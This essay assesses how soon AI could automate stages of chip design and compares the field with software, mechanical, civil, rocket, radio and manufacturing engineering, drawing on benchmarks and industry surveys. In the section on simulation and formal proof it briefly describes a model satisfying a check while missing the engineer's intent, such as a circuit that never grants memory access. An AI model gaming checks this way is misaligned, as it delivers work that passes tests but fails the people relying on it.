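None of these benchmarks tests ChipStack, AgentEngineer or Fuse. Synopsys's March and July announcements and Cadence's June announcement don't give scores on any public benchmark either. Even academic systems can be hard to check. Researchers who compared the four benchmarks wanted to re-score two earlier systems, HDLCoRe and RTL++, but found no public implementation of either.

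Verification agents are especially hard to compare because each one produces different kinds of tests and uses different tools. *AgentDV* (2026) therefore runs three language models through the same workflow and compares that workflow with asking the model once, rather than comparing its agent with others. Each model gets only one attempt per design. The EDA companies could publish similar tests of their own agents, which would at least show how much the agents add to the underlying models.

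Such a test would still leave out the engineers. The vendors' announcements don't describe a controlled trial, in which engineers are randomly assigned to work with or without the agents. Without one, a customer's improvement could come from an easier design, a better team or the attention a new tool attracts. A company could run a trial by applying the budget test's comparison of people, AI and teams to similar blocks from a real chip, then counting the faults found later. That count could take a year or more, because some faults appear only after the chip is made.

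## Why chip design might be automated early

Kulveit and Hadshar gave no reason to expect AI to take over chip design before other fields. Investors do have reasons. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), which reprints an investors' newsletter, says the industry now agrees that chip design suits AI systems that improve themselves. The case for early automation has five premises:

1. Chip designers produce text and data, which language models handle well.
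2. Software can check a design before anyone builds it, so an AI system can learn from each attempt.
3. The checks are fast enough to allow a great many attempts.
4. AI systems have enough designs and exercises to learn from.
5. AI companies need chips and can pay to automate their design.

These five conditions hold well for some stages of chip design and badly for others. If they all held well for every stage, chip design would be a strong candidate to be the first engineering field to enter the AI period.

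### Text, geometry and analogue circuits

Engineers use computer languages to write RTL, test programs and the scripts that control EDA tools, so a model that can write software has a head start. Tom's Hardware finds that the largest gains vendors claim are in these early stages.

Later stages deal with geometry and physics. A layout can fail because two wires run too close together or one corner of the chip gets too hot. Chip companies also increasingly join several pieces of silicon in one package, so their engineers have to simulate the heat, connections and package together.

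Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as the output of a microphone, are harder still. A digital circuit still reads a slightly low voltage as a 1, but the same error changes an analogue amplifier's output. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), on a 2022 industry survey, reports that nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates needed another round of manufacturing, called a respin, because of analogue flaws. Only about 16% of the cases involved the newest processes, so the problem isn't limited to the most advanced chips.

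But a program doesn't need language to work on geometry. Software has done most routing for decades, and AlphaChip learned to place macros from rewards alone. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that, according to AlphaChip's creators, it once arranged components in a ring, which surprised engineers but worked better. The chairman of Empyrean, a Chinese EDA company, claims that its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. Both stories are plausible, though they come from people with a commercial interest.

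Language models were applied to register-transfer level (RTL) design first because RTL is written as text. Later stages of chip design aren't done in text, but other kinds of program can automate them if they have a good way to score the results.

### Simulation, coverage and formal proof

Suppose an engineer designs a circuit that lets two processors share one memory. Simulation will find faults only in the cases she chooses to run.

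Coverage shows how many of the situations on her list came up in those cases, such as both processors requesting the memory in the same clock cycle. Even with full coverage, her list may leave out important situations, and the tests may not have checked the circuit's response each time.

In formal proof, an engineer states a property, such as "the two processors never get the memory at the same time". Software then tries to prove that the property holds for every possible sequence of requests, or finds a sequence that breaks it. A circuit with ten one-bit storage elements has at most 1,024 states, so a program could check them all, but with 300 elements the maximum is about 10^90. Proof software has better methods than checking states one by one, but engineers still use it mainly on individual blocks of a chip.

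AI developers can use these checks to search for designs and to train models. In a search, a model might write a hundred versions of a circuit, and the tools discard those that fail and rank the rest. In reinforcement learning, developers also reward the model for versions that pass.

The score has to measure the right thing. At first, the agents in the BLOOM project designed a processor that would have run slower than the original, because their score counted only the work done per clock cycle. OpenAI avoids this problem when it compares successive models. It gives them the RTL of two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asks for more instructions per second.

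A model trained on a check learns to satisfy the check, which may not be what the engineer wanted. Suppose the check is that two processors never get access to a shared memory at the same time. A circuit that never gives either processor access would pass. The engineer has to add that every request must eventually succeed, and perhaps that no processor may wait more than 20 cycles. A careful human designer would understand this without being told, but a search program will exploit any omission.

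Some failures also lie outside any single block. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published by Siemens's training site Verification Academy, points out that a product can fail even though its blocks are correct, its coverage is complete and its proofs succeed. For example, a power-saving unit might switch off a memory that the chip's built-in software will still try to read. The unit and the software could both meet their specifications, and the fault would be in an assumption that nobody wrote down.

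### How often the first chip works

Industry surveys suggest that such faults are common. Siemens and Wilson Research Group regularly ask engineers whether the first manufactured version of their chip was good enough for production. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports that only 5% said yes, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Most reported several rounds of manufacturing.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on manufactured chips and the rest on FPGAs. Five percent of 320 is only 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall since 2024.

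The longer decline is less certain because the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024. The success rate was about 30% for two decades and 24% in 2022. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that participants in those earlier surveys came from industry mailing lists, including the Academy's own members, while a company now supplies qualified participants.

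Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a failed first version isn't necessarily a disaster or a surprise. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who runs the survey, warns against blaming the decline on any single cause. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), he mentions carmakers and cloud companies that have begun to design their own chips without the experience of established firms. Chips also contain more processors and depend more on software than they used to.

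Specifications are a large part of the problem. Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins to "design errors due to changes in the spec". The 2022 survey listed design errors and specification problems as separate causes, so his figure may combine the two. Either way, better automatic checking of a design against its specification wouldn't catch a fault in the specification itself.

Chip companies already spend much of their effort finding faults. Verification takes roughly half of project time in the 2026 survey, and Foster has written that it should get 60% to 70% of engineering effort. Huxiu quotes figures of about 60% for verification and another 25% for RTL design from a report by ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for this work. These are shares of time or effort, not money, and both Siemens and ChipAgents benefit when customers take verification seriously.

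The low success rate means that the checks miss many of the faults that matter, so an AI system that learns only from those checks will miss them too. But it also means that an AI system wouldn't have to be close to perfect to beat human teams, whose first attempt succeeds one time in twenty.

AI hasn't visibly improved results so far. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants say they use AI in verification beyond trial projects, though the survey's definition includes older machine-learning methods. Only 9% describe it as broadly integrated. Success fell while many teams were using AI, but they may have been building harder chips. The survey can't separate the effect of AI from that of chip difficulty.

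### How long the answers take

A simulation of a small block can finish in a minute, so one computer can test about 1,440 versions a day. Physical design is much slower. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some tools take "days to weeks" to run, and that a tool that takes hours or days to return a value gives AI developers "a much different problem to solve". At two days per run, one computer can test about 180 versions a year.

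Companies can run many versions of a design at the same time, but this doesn't help when each attempt depends on the result of the one before. Thirty successive revisions at two days each take 60 days, however many computers the company owns. Early results can also mislead. According to Huxiu, a version that looks better after logic synthesis is often no better once software has placed the gates and routed the wires, and finding this out can take days.

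One solution is to train a fast program, called a surrogate model, to predict the slow tools' results. Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, leads a project that uses surrogates to design chips for extreme cold and radiation. The surrogates compare millions of options within minutes, and only the most promising ones go through the full process. The researchers report a speedup of about 500 times, but only for designing a method of reading quantum bits and the corresponding FPGA firmware. For whole chips, they aim to get from specification to manufacture in weeks instead of months.

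Surrogates make errors, and a large search tends to find them. If a program picks the best of a million layouts by predicted speed, it is likely to pick one whose speed the surrogate overestimated, so the slow tools still have to check the top candidates. AlphaChip's critics found a similar weakness in its quickly computed reward.

Special hardware helps engineers check whole chips. Siemens (2026) says that its FPGA-based system ran and recorded trillions of clock cycles of Nvidia designs in a few days. That is a lot compared with ordinary simulation, but a chip running at 1 GHz completes a trillion cycles in less than 17 minutes, so a fault that appears only after a week of normal use could still go undetected.

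Feedback is fast for RTL blocks, slow for layouts and whole chips, and slowest for architecture. Architects may not learn whether they chose the right balance of computing and memory until customers have used the chip for a year.

### Secret designs and practice environments

Language models learned to program partly from the vast amount of published code, but chip companies keep their best designs secret, and most open-source processors are small or come from universities. Huxiu considers data and reusable designs the main barrier in the field, because chip companies hold the real designs, the engineers' experience and the results from manufactured chips. Participants in the 2026 survey also named the availability and quality of data among the main obstacles to using AI.

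EDA companies can't freely share their customers' work. *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Synopsys have promised not to train their joint model, GPT-Synopsys, on customer data. Start-ups that design chips themselves may find it even harder to get data, since chip companies see them as competitors.

A large chip company can train AI on its own archive, as Google did when it pre-trained AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs. Smaller companies can let an outside agent learn from their past problems while keeping control of their designs, which is why ChipAgents offers to run its product inside a customer's own cloud account. But other companies can't use what a model learns inside one company, so each has to build up its own experience.

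Start-ups are also building practice environments for AI laboratories. Each combines a task, the tools to do it and an automatic way to score the result. For example, an engineer could take a working network switch, introduce a fault that makes it drop one packet in a million, and ask a model to find and repair the fault. A simulator would score the repair. The engineer could plant many different faults in the same switch, so a few good designs could provide thousands of exercises.

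This kind of practice can probably make up for much of the missing data on RTL and debugging. It is less useful for faults that nobody has thought of, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it. It also can't replace experience in architecture. Even a company that makes five chips a year sees only five results, and each also depends on the price, the software and what competitors released that year.

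### Ricursive and the AI laboratories

AI companies have strong reasons to pay for automated chip design, because they need more computing power than they can easily buy and engineers are scarce. Huxiu puts the industry's labour costs for chip design at more than $80 billion a year and says about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to recruit people who know the advanced tools. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring four times as many engineers.

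Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate chip design. The company launched that December with $35 million to create a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Less than two months later, it announced another $300 million in funding at a valuation of $4 billion (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). Nvidia's venture-capital arm was one of the investors.

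Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately. Ricursive says its system optimises the whole chip at once, which could find savings across the boundaries between blocks. In its launch announcement, Ricursive promised to speed up every stage of design. etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a narrower plan, in which Ricursive takes over once the specification, architecture, RTL and verification are finished. Engineers would still do those earlier stages, which take up most of their time.

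There is little public evidence that the system works. When Ricursive raised the $300 million, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmark results, so its value rested mostly on the founders' earlier work. Ricursive has since released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model in its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that the model cost $32 million to develop and scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step programming tasks, ahead of several much larger open models. Those results come from Ricursive itself, and the benchmark does not measure chip design.

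Goldie expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, which averages more than sixfold a year. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but AI laboratories are also spending money on chip design. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic is hiring a team to develop its own chips.

Synopsys (2026) describes its agreement with OpenAI as a multi-year partnership. OpenAI gets a licence to use Synopsys' tools to develop its model, and the two companies will share the revenue from a service that combines the model, the computing and the tool licences. OpenAI can therefore train the model with the same software that engineers trust to check their designs, which may be worth more to OpenAI than the revenue.

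Investors are also funding work on the earliest stages of chip design. In June, Architect Labs, which designed Redwood, raised $24 million from investors including Jeff Dean, then Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and executives from OpenAI and Nvidia (Cherney, *Architect Labs raises $24 million*). Ebrahim Hussain, a founder of Architect Labs, said customers' biggest problem was choosing an architecture to suit their workload, rather than laying out the chip.

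The premise about money and motive is the easiest to accept, but it supports the conclusion least. Money pays for more attempts, more practice environments and faster surrogate models, but it doesn't let a chip architect know which AI models people will be running in three years.

### When a mistake costs $30 million

Even if all five premises held, companies might keep people involved because mistakes are so expensive. Beyond the price of a mask set, which Krishna and colleagues estimate at more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip, a respin takes months, and Foster warns that at the most advanced processes it can make a company lose an entire product cycle. Unlike a software company, which can send out a correction after release, a chip company usually can't change a circuit it has already sold.

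High costs give companies a reason to choose whoever makes fewer mistakes, human or AI, and the first version of a chip designed by people usually needs correcting. If an AI system got five of its first ten chips right in a field where people succeed 5% of the time, the chance of a system no better than people doing that well would be less than one in 10,000. Companies would notice quickly and have a strong reason to switch.

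Small differences are much harder to detect. Suppose an AI system gets the first chip right 90% of the time, and an engineer's review raises this to 92%. Counting only the mask set, the review saves an average of $600,000 per chip and is well worth paying for. But a company counting failed chips would need about 3,200 designs with the review and 3,200 without it to detect the difference reliably. No company makes nearly that many designs, so it couldn't tell a reviewer who saves $600,000 per chip from one who adds nothing, and it would be sensible to keep both.

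Companies could learn more by planting faults in old designs and recording which ones reviewers catch but the AI misses. This would be far cheaper than waiting for chips to fail, but it would leave doubt about unfamiliar faults, which are the main reason to want a second opinion.

People may therefore stay on as reviewers for years after they stop improving designs. By the budget test, the field would already be in the AI period, but nobody could be sure of it. Human review matters most just before tape-out. A fault that simulation catches in the RTL wastes only a little computing time, so companies have less reason to make a person approve each change at that stage. The same is true of FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after a mistake, and of older manufacturing processes, whose masks are much cheaper.

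### Which stages might pass to AI first

The premises give different answers for different parts of the work.

| Work | Main form | Can software judge the result? | Usual wait for a result | What AI can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving an existing block | Code | Yes, against the old version | Minutes to hours | The block itself |
| Writing and testing a familiar block | Code | Mostly, if the specification is right | Minutes to hours | Open designs, archives, practice environments |
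| Digital layout | Geometry | Yes, but with trade-offs | Hours to weeks | Mostly company archives |
| Checking a whole chip with its software | Code and workloads | Only in part | Hours to days, and some faults appear only in the finished chip | Mostly company archives |
| Analogue circuits | Physics and geometry | Only in part | Varies widely | Mostly company archives |
| Architecture and specification | Text and judgement | No, not whether it is the right chip | Up to several years | Few examples with known results |

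Improving an existing circuit block is the first task to be automated, because the old version provides a starting point and can be used to check every output of the new one. The arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño are an example. Writing and testing familiar blocks should come next, since agents already do much of that work and fail mainly when the specification is vague.

Digital layout could come next, even though language models are weak at it, because conventional software already automates most of it and the results are measurable. The main obstacle is that the tools are slow, which faster surrogate models would help with. Whole-chip verification will probably take longer, because its hardest faults come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. Analogue design is similarly hard to check, and its circuits are more sensitive to small physical effects.

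Architecture and specification are likely to be the last parts of chip design to be automated. AI systems can already propose architectures, as Verkor's did for VerTQ, but neither design tools nor a practice environment can score the choice of a chip's purpose in advance.

If AI takes over the stages in this order, chip design could become mostly automated well before it enters the AI period. Experts interviewed for Huxiu's newsletter said that writing RTL and checking that it works correctly can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. If AI reduced that to one month and nothing else changed, the project would still take 11 to 13 months. Engineers would spend a larger share of that time deciding what to build, the stage where the case for early automation is weakest.

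## How other engineering fields compare

Even if chip design suits AI very well, another field could come first if it suits AI better. The table scores seven kinds of engineering on four traits that make automation easier, from 3 (helps a lot) to 1 (helps little). The scores are rough judgements.

| Field | Is the design digital? | Can software check it? | How fast is feedback? | How much data is there? |
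|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3: the code is the product | 2: tests catch many faults, but not a wrong goal | 3: often minutes | 3: vast amounts of published code |
| Digital chips | 3: code, then a layout file | 2: blocks well, whole chips less well | 2: minutes for a block, months for silicon | 2: open designs exist, but the best are secret |
| Radio and analogue circuits | 2: a layout, but small physical effects matter | 2: simulators are good but slow | 2: seconds with a trained model, months for silicon | 2: simulators can produce examples |
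| Mechanical parts | 2: a drawing file, but parts must also fit and last | 2: shape and stress, but function only in part | 2: minutes to simulate, days or weeks to make | 1: mostly company archives |
| Rocket and jet engines | 2: a drawing file, but heat and materials matter greatly | 1: combustion is hard to simulate | 1: weeks for a small rocket engine, years for a jet engine | 1: few engines, and mostly secret tests |
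| Buildings and bridges | 2: drawings for one particular site | 2: loads and written rules, but not the ground | 1: years, and failures are rare | 1: every project differs |
| Chip-making processes | 2: a list of machine settings | 1: simulators are only approximate | 2: hours or days | 1: about a hundred costly experiments |

Software ranks ahead of chip design, mainly because programmers get results sooner and AI has more examples to learn from. Digital chips rank second, only slightly ahead of radio circuits. Adding up the scores would oversimplify the comparison, because one weak trait can hold back a whole field.

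### Software engineering

Software has most of chip design's advantages for AI, and to a greater degree. A programmer can test a change within minutes and doesn't have to pay for masks, and language models have been trained on far more ordinary code than RTL.

Coding agents have already changed ordinary software practice by helping to write and maintain programs, fix reported faults and review changes, according to *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026), a study of agents that set up fluid simulations. It says people now expect similar gains in engineering simulation. In OpenAI's Jalapeño project, AI made selected software routines much faster but the chip's main computing units only slightly smaller. Speed and area are different measures, but the software seems to have had more room for improvement.

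The share of code AI writes and the share of hours it works are both poor measures of how much people still contribute. Suppose AI writes 95% of a payroll program, and a programmer then spends two hours finding that it pays people twice if they change departments mid-month. The company couldn't have used the program without her, so the project is still in the Cyborg period.

Unclear requirements could keep software in the Cyborg period longer than some parts of chip design. An adder has an exact definition, but customers often discover what they want from a program only after using it. Software companies can also release a program early and correct it later, so they have less reason to settle every requirement in advance.

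If software counts as engineering, chip design probably won't be the first field in which AI does most of the work, though individual circuits could still be among the first products designed with no human contribution. If the claim covers only physical products, chip design remains a strong candidate, but much of its lead comes from RTL and testing, the stages most like software. The same language models do these stages and write software, so progress in one should soon help the other.

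### Mechanical parts

Mechanical engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A good CAD file records the dimensions and construction steps as well as the final shape, so if an engineer widens a shaft, the hole around it can widen automatically.

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 cases from engineering practice. The model correctly classified all 12 parts in one test. In another 12 tasks, it designed objects from written descriptions and met every listed requirement, though some designs had gaps or lacked mechanical connections that weren't on the list.

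Astra did worse when parts had to fit together or change size. In three tasks based on drawings of objects with several parts, the parts fitted together in one case, overlapped in another, and couldn't form a complete assembly in the third. Astra also rebuilt 11 finished shapes as editable files, but only four passed both the initial check and all ten changes to their dimensions. The slowest of the 55 cases took 221 minutes. Zou and colleagues conclude that professionals still need to check the results.

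A larger test had similar results. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, scored 61%. The score gives partial credit for a similar shape and correct dimensions, so it doesn't mean 61% of the parts were right. The same system scored 85% on the 40 tasks that used engineering drawings, which implies about 45% on the 60 text tasks if every task counts equally.

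Some of that gap may come from the grading. One text task describes a plate with triangular openings and lists 86 dimensions. The grader gives credit for most of them only if it can measure them in the file's construction steps, so a correct shape built in an unexpected way could lose points. The benchmark also comes from a company that works on AI for CAD, so independent tests would make the results more reliable.

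*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) found that eight models were much better at editing an existing part than at creating one. In chip design, too, AI has had its clearest successes with existing circuits. The eight models still struggled with complicated edits and with matching how a reference part responds to a load. When two parts had to join, the models often found the right area but not the exact faces or edges that should meet.

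Mechanical engineers have no equivalent of the software that can check whether a redesigned circuit, such as a multiplier, still gives the same answers as the old one. Whether a redesigned bracket will still do its job depends on what people bolt to it, how hot it gets and how long it has to last.

### Simulating stress and flow

Engineers can simulate stress, heat and airflow before they build anything, and AI agents can now set up many of these simulations. The agents' reported success rates are hard to compare because their tasks differ. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that its agent succeeded on the first try 85.4% of the time and eventually 97.8% of the time. An earlier system by Bauer and colleagues succeeded about 60% of the time in one try, but it had to write a complete simulation program, while the newer agent only fills in settings for a program that people have already checked.

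A simulation can also finish normally but give a wrong answer. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source fluid simulator. An agent passed a task only if the simulation finished, the calculation was numerically sound, and the result the engineer wanted met the task's requirements.

On 100 difficult tasks, Yin and colleagues' agent finished 72 simulations but passed only six tasks. Three other agents finished between eight and 27 simulations each and passed no tasks. On an easier set of 126 tasks, Yin and colleagues' agent finished 98% and passed 41%. All four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not one of the strongest models of 2026, so a better model might pass more. But the results show that a program running to completion is weak evidence that its simulation is correct.

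Combustion is particularly difficult. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that coding agents could simulate simple two-dimensional flows, partly because OpenFOAM's detailed error messages helped them find mistakes. In early attempts at high-speed combustion, the simulations often crashed or became unstable. The agents also had trouble with mistakes that produce no error message, such as failing to represent an obstacle properly.

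*Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that FlamePilot, an agent built for combustion research, succeeded on seven of 16 difficult flow cases (a success rate of 0.438). The previous best system succeeded on four. Most cases in the benchmark don't involve combustion, so even this result is weak evidence of how well AI can design an engine.

### Rocket and jet engines

Rocket engines provide better evidence that an automatically generated design can work when built in metal. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has a program called Noyron that turns targets such as thrust into a shape ready for 3D printing. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) confirms that an engine designed this way ran at AEL's test facility with a thrust of 5 kilonewtons (kN).

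LEAP 71 later fired two methane engines with 20 kN of thrust each, enough to hold up about two tonnes. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks. One engine had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle and ran steadily, with combustion efficiency above 93%. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike. It reached full pressure, but problems during start-up limited it to one burn. The performance figures come from LEAP 71.

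The company says Noyron designed the engines without direct human input, but people had already given it much of the knowledge it needed. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* explains that the program contains physical laws, engineering principles, manufacturing limits and lessons from earlier tests. The Exploration Company, a European space company that has licensed Noyron, will still check and test every design as usual.

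Making and testing an engine also takes a lot of human work. Fraunhofer ILT, a German laser-research institute, describes how separate organisations printed a smaller aerospike engine, removed the loose powder, heat-treated the metal and prepared the engine for firing.

LEAP 71 fired roughly one engine a month for 18 months, or about 18 in total. One computer can simulate 1,440 versions of a small chip block in a day if each takes a minute. Larger engines take even longer to build and test. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* (2026) reports that one took 289 hours, or 12 days, just to print. Aspire Space (2026) announced that engine in March and planned to fire it later in the year.

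An airliner engine takes much longer to develop. Boom Supersonic decided to build its own in 2022 and fired the core, the part that compresses air and burns fuel, in November 2026. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026) reports that the core started on the second try and that Boom expects to test the complete engine around mid-2027. AI could shorten the design work, but Boom would still have to make the parts, run the engine and find out what breaks.

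### Buildings and bridges

Civil engineers have for decades used software to calculate loads, and programs can check designs against many building code requirements. But the soil and surroundings differ at every site, and engineers can't build a thousand versions of a bridge to find the best one. In many places, a licensed engineer must also approve the drawings and take legal responsibility for them.

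A hotel disaster in Kansas City shows why such approval can be valuable. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. A later change used two sets of shorter rods and hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers responsible.

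A program could easily have calculated the new load. It was harder to notice that a small change during construction needed a new calculation. An AI system with access to every drawing and message might be better at this than a busy engineer, but several companies usually keep those records separately.

As with chips, a required signature wouldn't by itself keep civil engineering in the Cyborg period. But the law would make it hard to tell whether engineers still improve the designs, because a company couldn't build ordinary bridges without an engineer's approval to see whether they did as well as approved ones. Serious failures are also so rare that a fair comparison could take decades.

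### Radio and analogue circuits

Some circuits on a chip handle radio signals. At high frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal strongly affects a signal passing through it. Engineers traditionally build these circuits from shapes they understand, such as coils and straight lines.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead uses inverse design, as designers of nanoscale optical devices do. The group's program divides an area into small squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network trained on simulated examples predicts how much of a signal each pattern will pass or reflect at different frequencies. A search program changes the squares, keeps the patterns that come closest to the target and repeats the process. A grid of 25 by 25 squares allows 2^625 patterns, or about 10^188, so the search can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

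The group published a general version of the method in Nature Communications in 2024. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a study of radio-circuit design, cites the group's later demonstration of power amplifiers that strengthen signals at frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz. Other researchers have used similar patterns. *TACS-RF* (2026) cites work by Chenna and Hashemi on amplifiers with patterns in several layers of metal.

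Many of the patterns look random, and engineers find it hard to explain why they work. An engineer who can't interpret a pattern is unlikely to improve it by moving a few squares, so people may already add very little to this step. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) examines whether language models can interpret these patterns.

But a design that people can't interpret is hard to repair. Suppose a manufactured circuit works best at 58 GHz instead of 60. An engineer might know which line to shorten in a conventional design, but with a pixel pattern she would probably have to correct the simulator and run the search again. In 2026 Sengupta's group presented a method that lets designers choose a style anywhere between classical and non-intuitive, which suggests that understandable circuits still have some value.

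AI has also done well at designing radio filters, which pass some frequencies and block others. *Alpha-RF* (2026) reports that its program's designs matched or beat those of experienced engineers and took seconds instead of hours, though the program's developers made this comparison themselves. Even if the result holds up, someone still has to decide which frequencies the radio needs and how much space the filter can occupy.

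### People and algorithms compete to make a chip

The best comparison of people, algorithms and teams comes from chip manufacturing. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, turned a common factory problem into a game.

Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. They chose recipes of 11 machine settings, including pressure, power and temperature. For each recipe, a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, and players won once all six met the target. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

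Six process engineers with doctorates played the game. They usually tried four recipes per batch and changed one or two settings at a time. They made rapid progress at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three junior ones to make the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000.

Three algorithms played the same game using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The method balances testing settings that look promising against testing settings with little data. The algorithms had no prior information about etching and started with 32 random recipes. Each made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the expert's. One of the other 287 attempts was continued until it reached the target, at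 a cost of $739,000.

Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings to search. At the earliest point, the algorithms beat the engineer's cost in only 20% to 43% of attempts. At the middle point, the best algorithm reduced the median total cost to $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's additional experiments cost more than they saved.

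This is a clear example of the Cyborg period. People, algorithms and human-algorithm teams did the same task and were measured by the same costs, and the teams did best. The best plan divided the work between person and algorithm, since handing over too early or too late made the result worse.

The costs didn't include wages or computing, but adding them would probably not change which approach won. Without an engineer, the best algorithm cost more than $105,000 in 89% of its attempts, so the engineer's help typically saved more than $53,000. If that help took a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000. Even at ten times that wage, which is roughly the price change that Gavenčiak's definition of the Cyborg period allows for, the help would typically cost less than it saved.

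The game, however, covered only one process and a handful of players, and nobody etched a real wafer. The simulator is also "not precisely predictive", according to the summary of a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*. The rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. After their random start, they tried one recipe per batch at $2,000 per recipe, while an engineer who tried four at once paid $1,250 per recipe.

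### Later experiments with manufacturing recipes

Later research supports the value of teams, but one study claims that a newer algorithm can do without them. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) found that Bayesian optimisation alone again failed to produce correct recipes, but reports that its own method beat both human engineers and Lam's combination of people and algorithms. If independent researchers confirmed this, it would be evidence that finding such recipes is moving into the AI period.

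In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used real wafers to study laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. An expert usually needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product. There were 11 settings to choose, as in the etching game.

The algorithm went first and the expert last, the reverse of Lam's order. Starting from a standard recipe, an expert working without the algorithm reached 3.01 wafers an hour on production wafers. The algorithm's main recipe reached 2.81, and its best acceptable variant 3.25. An expert then refined the algorithm's work and reached 4.03, 34% faster than the expert recipe made without the algorithm. The chips' average strength was about the same on the front and slightly lower on the back.

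The paper's introduction attributes the whole 34% gain to the algorithm's recipes, but the algorithm alone gained at most 8%. Experts had also decided how much weight the algorithm should give speed relative to strength and other qualities. Leeftink and colleagues tested each final recipe on only one wafer, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The team's advantage is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests people can be useful at the end of a project as well as the beginning.

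Language models may be able to supply some of the knowledge that these algorithms lacked. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the patterns on chip masks so that they print correctly. Bayesian optimisation can tune settings chosen in advance, but engineers often add new rules after they see where a pattern fails. The agent can read process manuals, add its own rules and test them with commercial software.

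Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with more knowledge of the process could take over from people earlier. In their game, handing over at the middle of the five points cost the least. If the cheapest point moved to the very start, this kind of work would be close to the AI period.

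## AI in the design of nanoscale structures and molecular machines

Designers of nanoscale optical devices use inverse design, as Sengupta's group does for radio circuits. Optical devices are the easiest nanoscale designs to check and make, followed by proteins, then new materials and finally molecular machines. AI has taken over the design work in roughly the same order.

### Bending light around a corner

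An optical chip carries light along thin strips of silicon called waveguides. If a strip turns a sharp corner, much of the light escapes. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues, 2026) uses a waveguide bend to explain inverse design. The designer marks out a small area at the corner and specifies where the light enters and leaves, and how much of it should get through. A program then calculates where in that area to put silicon.

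A block 2 micrometres on a side, divided into 20-nanometre cells that are each solid or empty, has a million cells and 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, too many for the program to try. The program instead starts with cells that can take any value between solid and empty. For each cell, it calculates whether a little more silicon would send more light to the exit.

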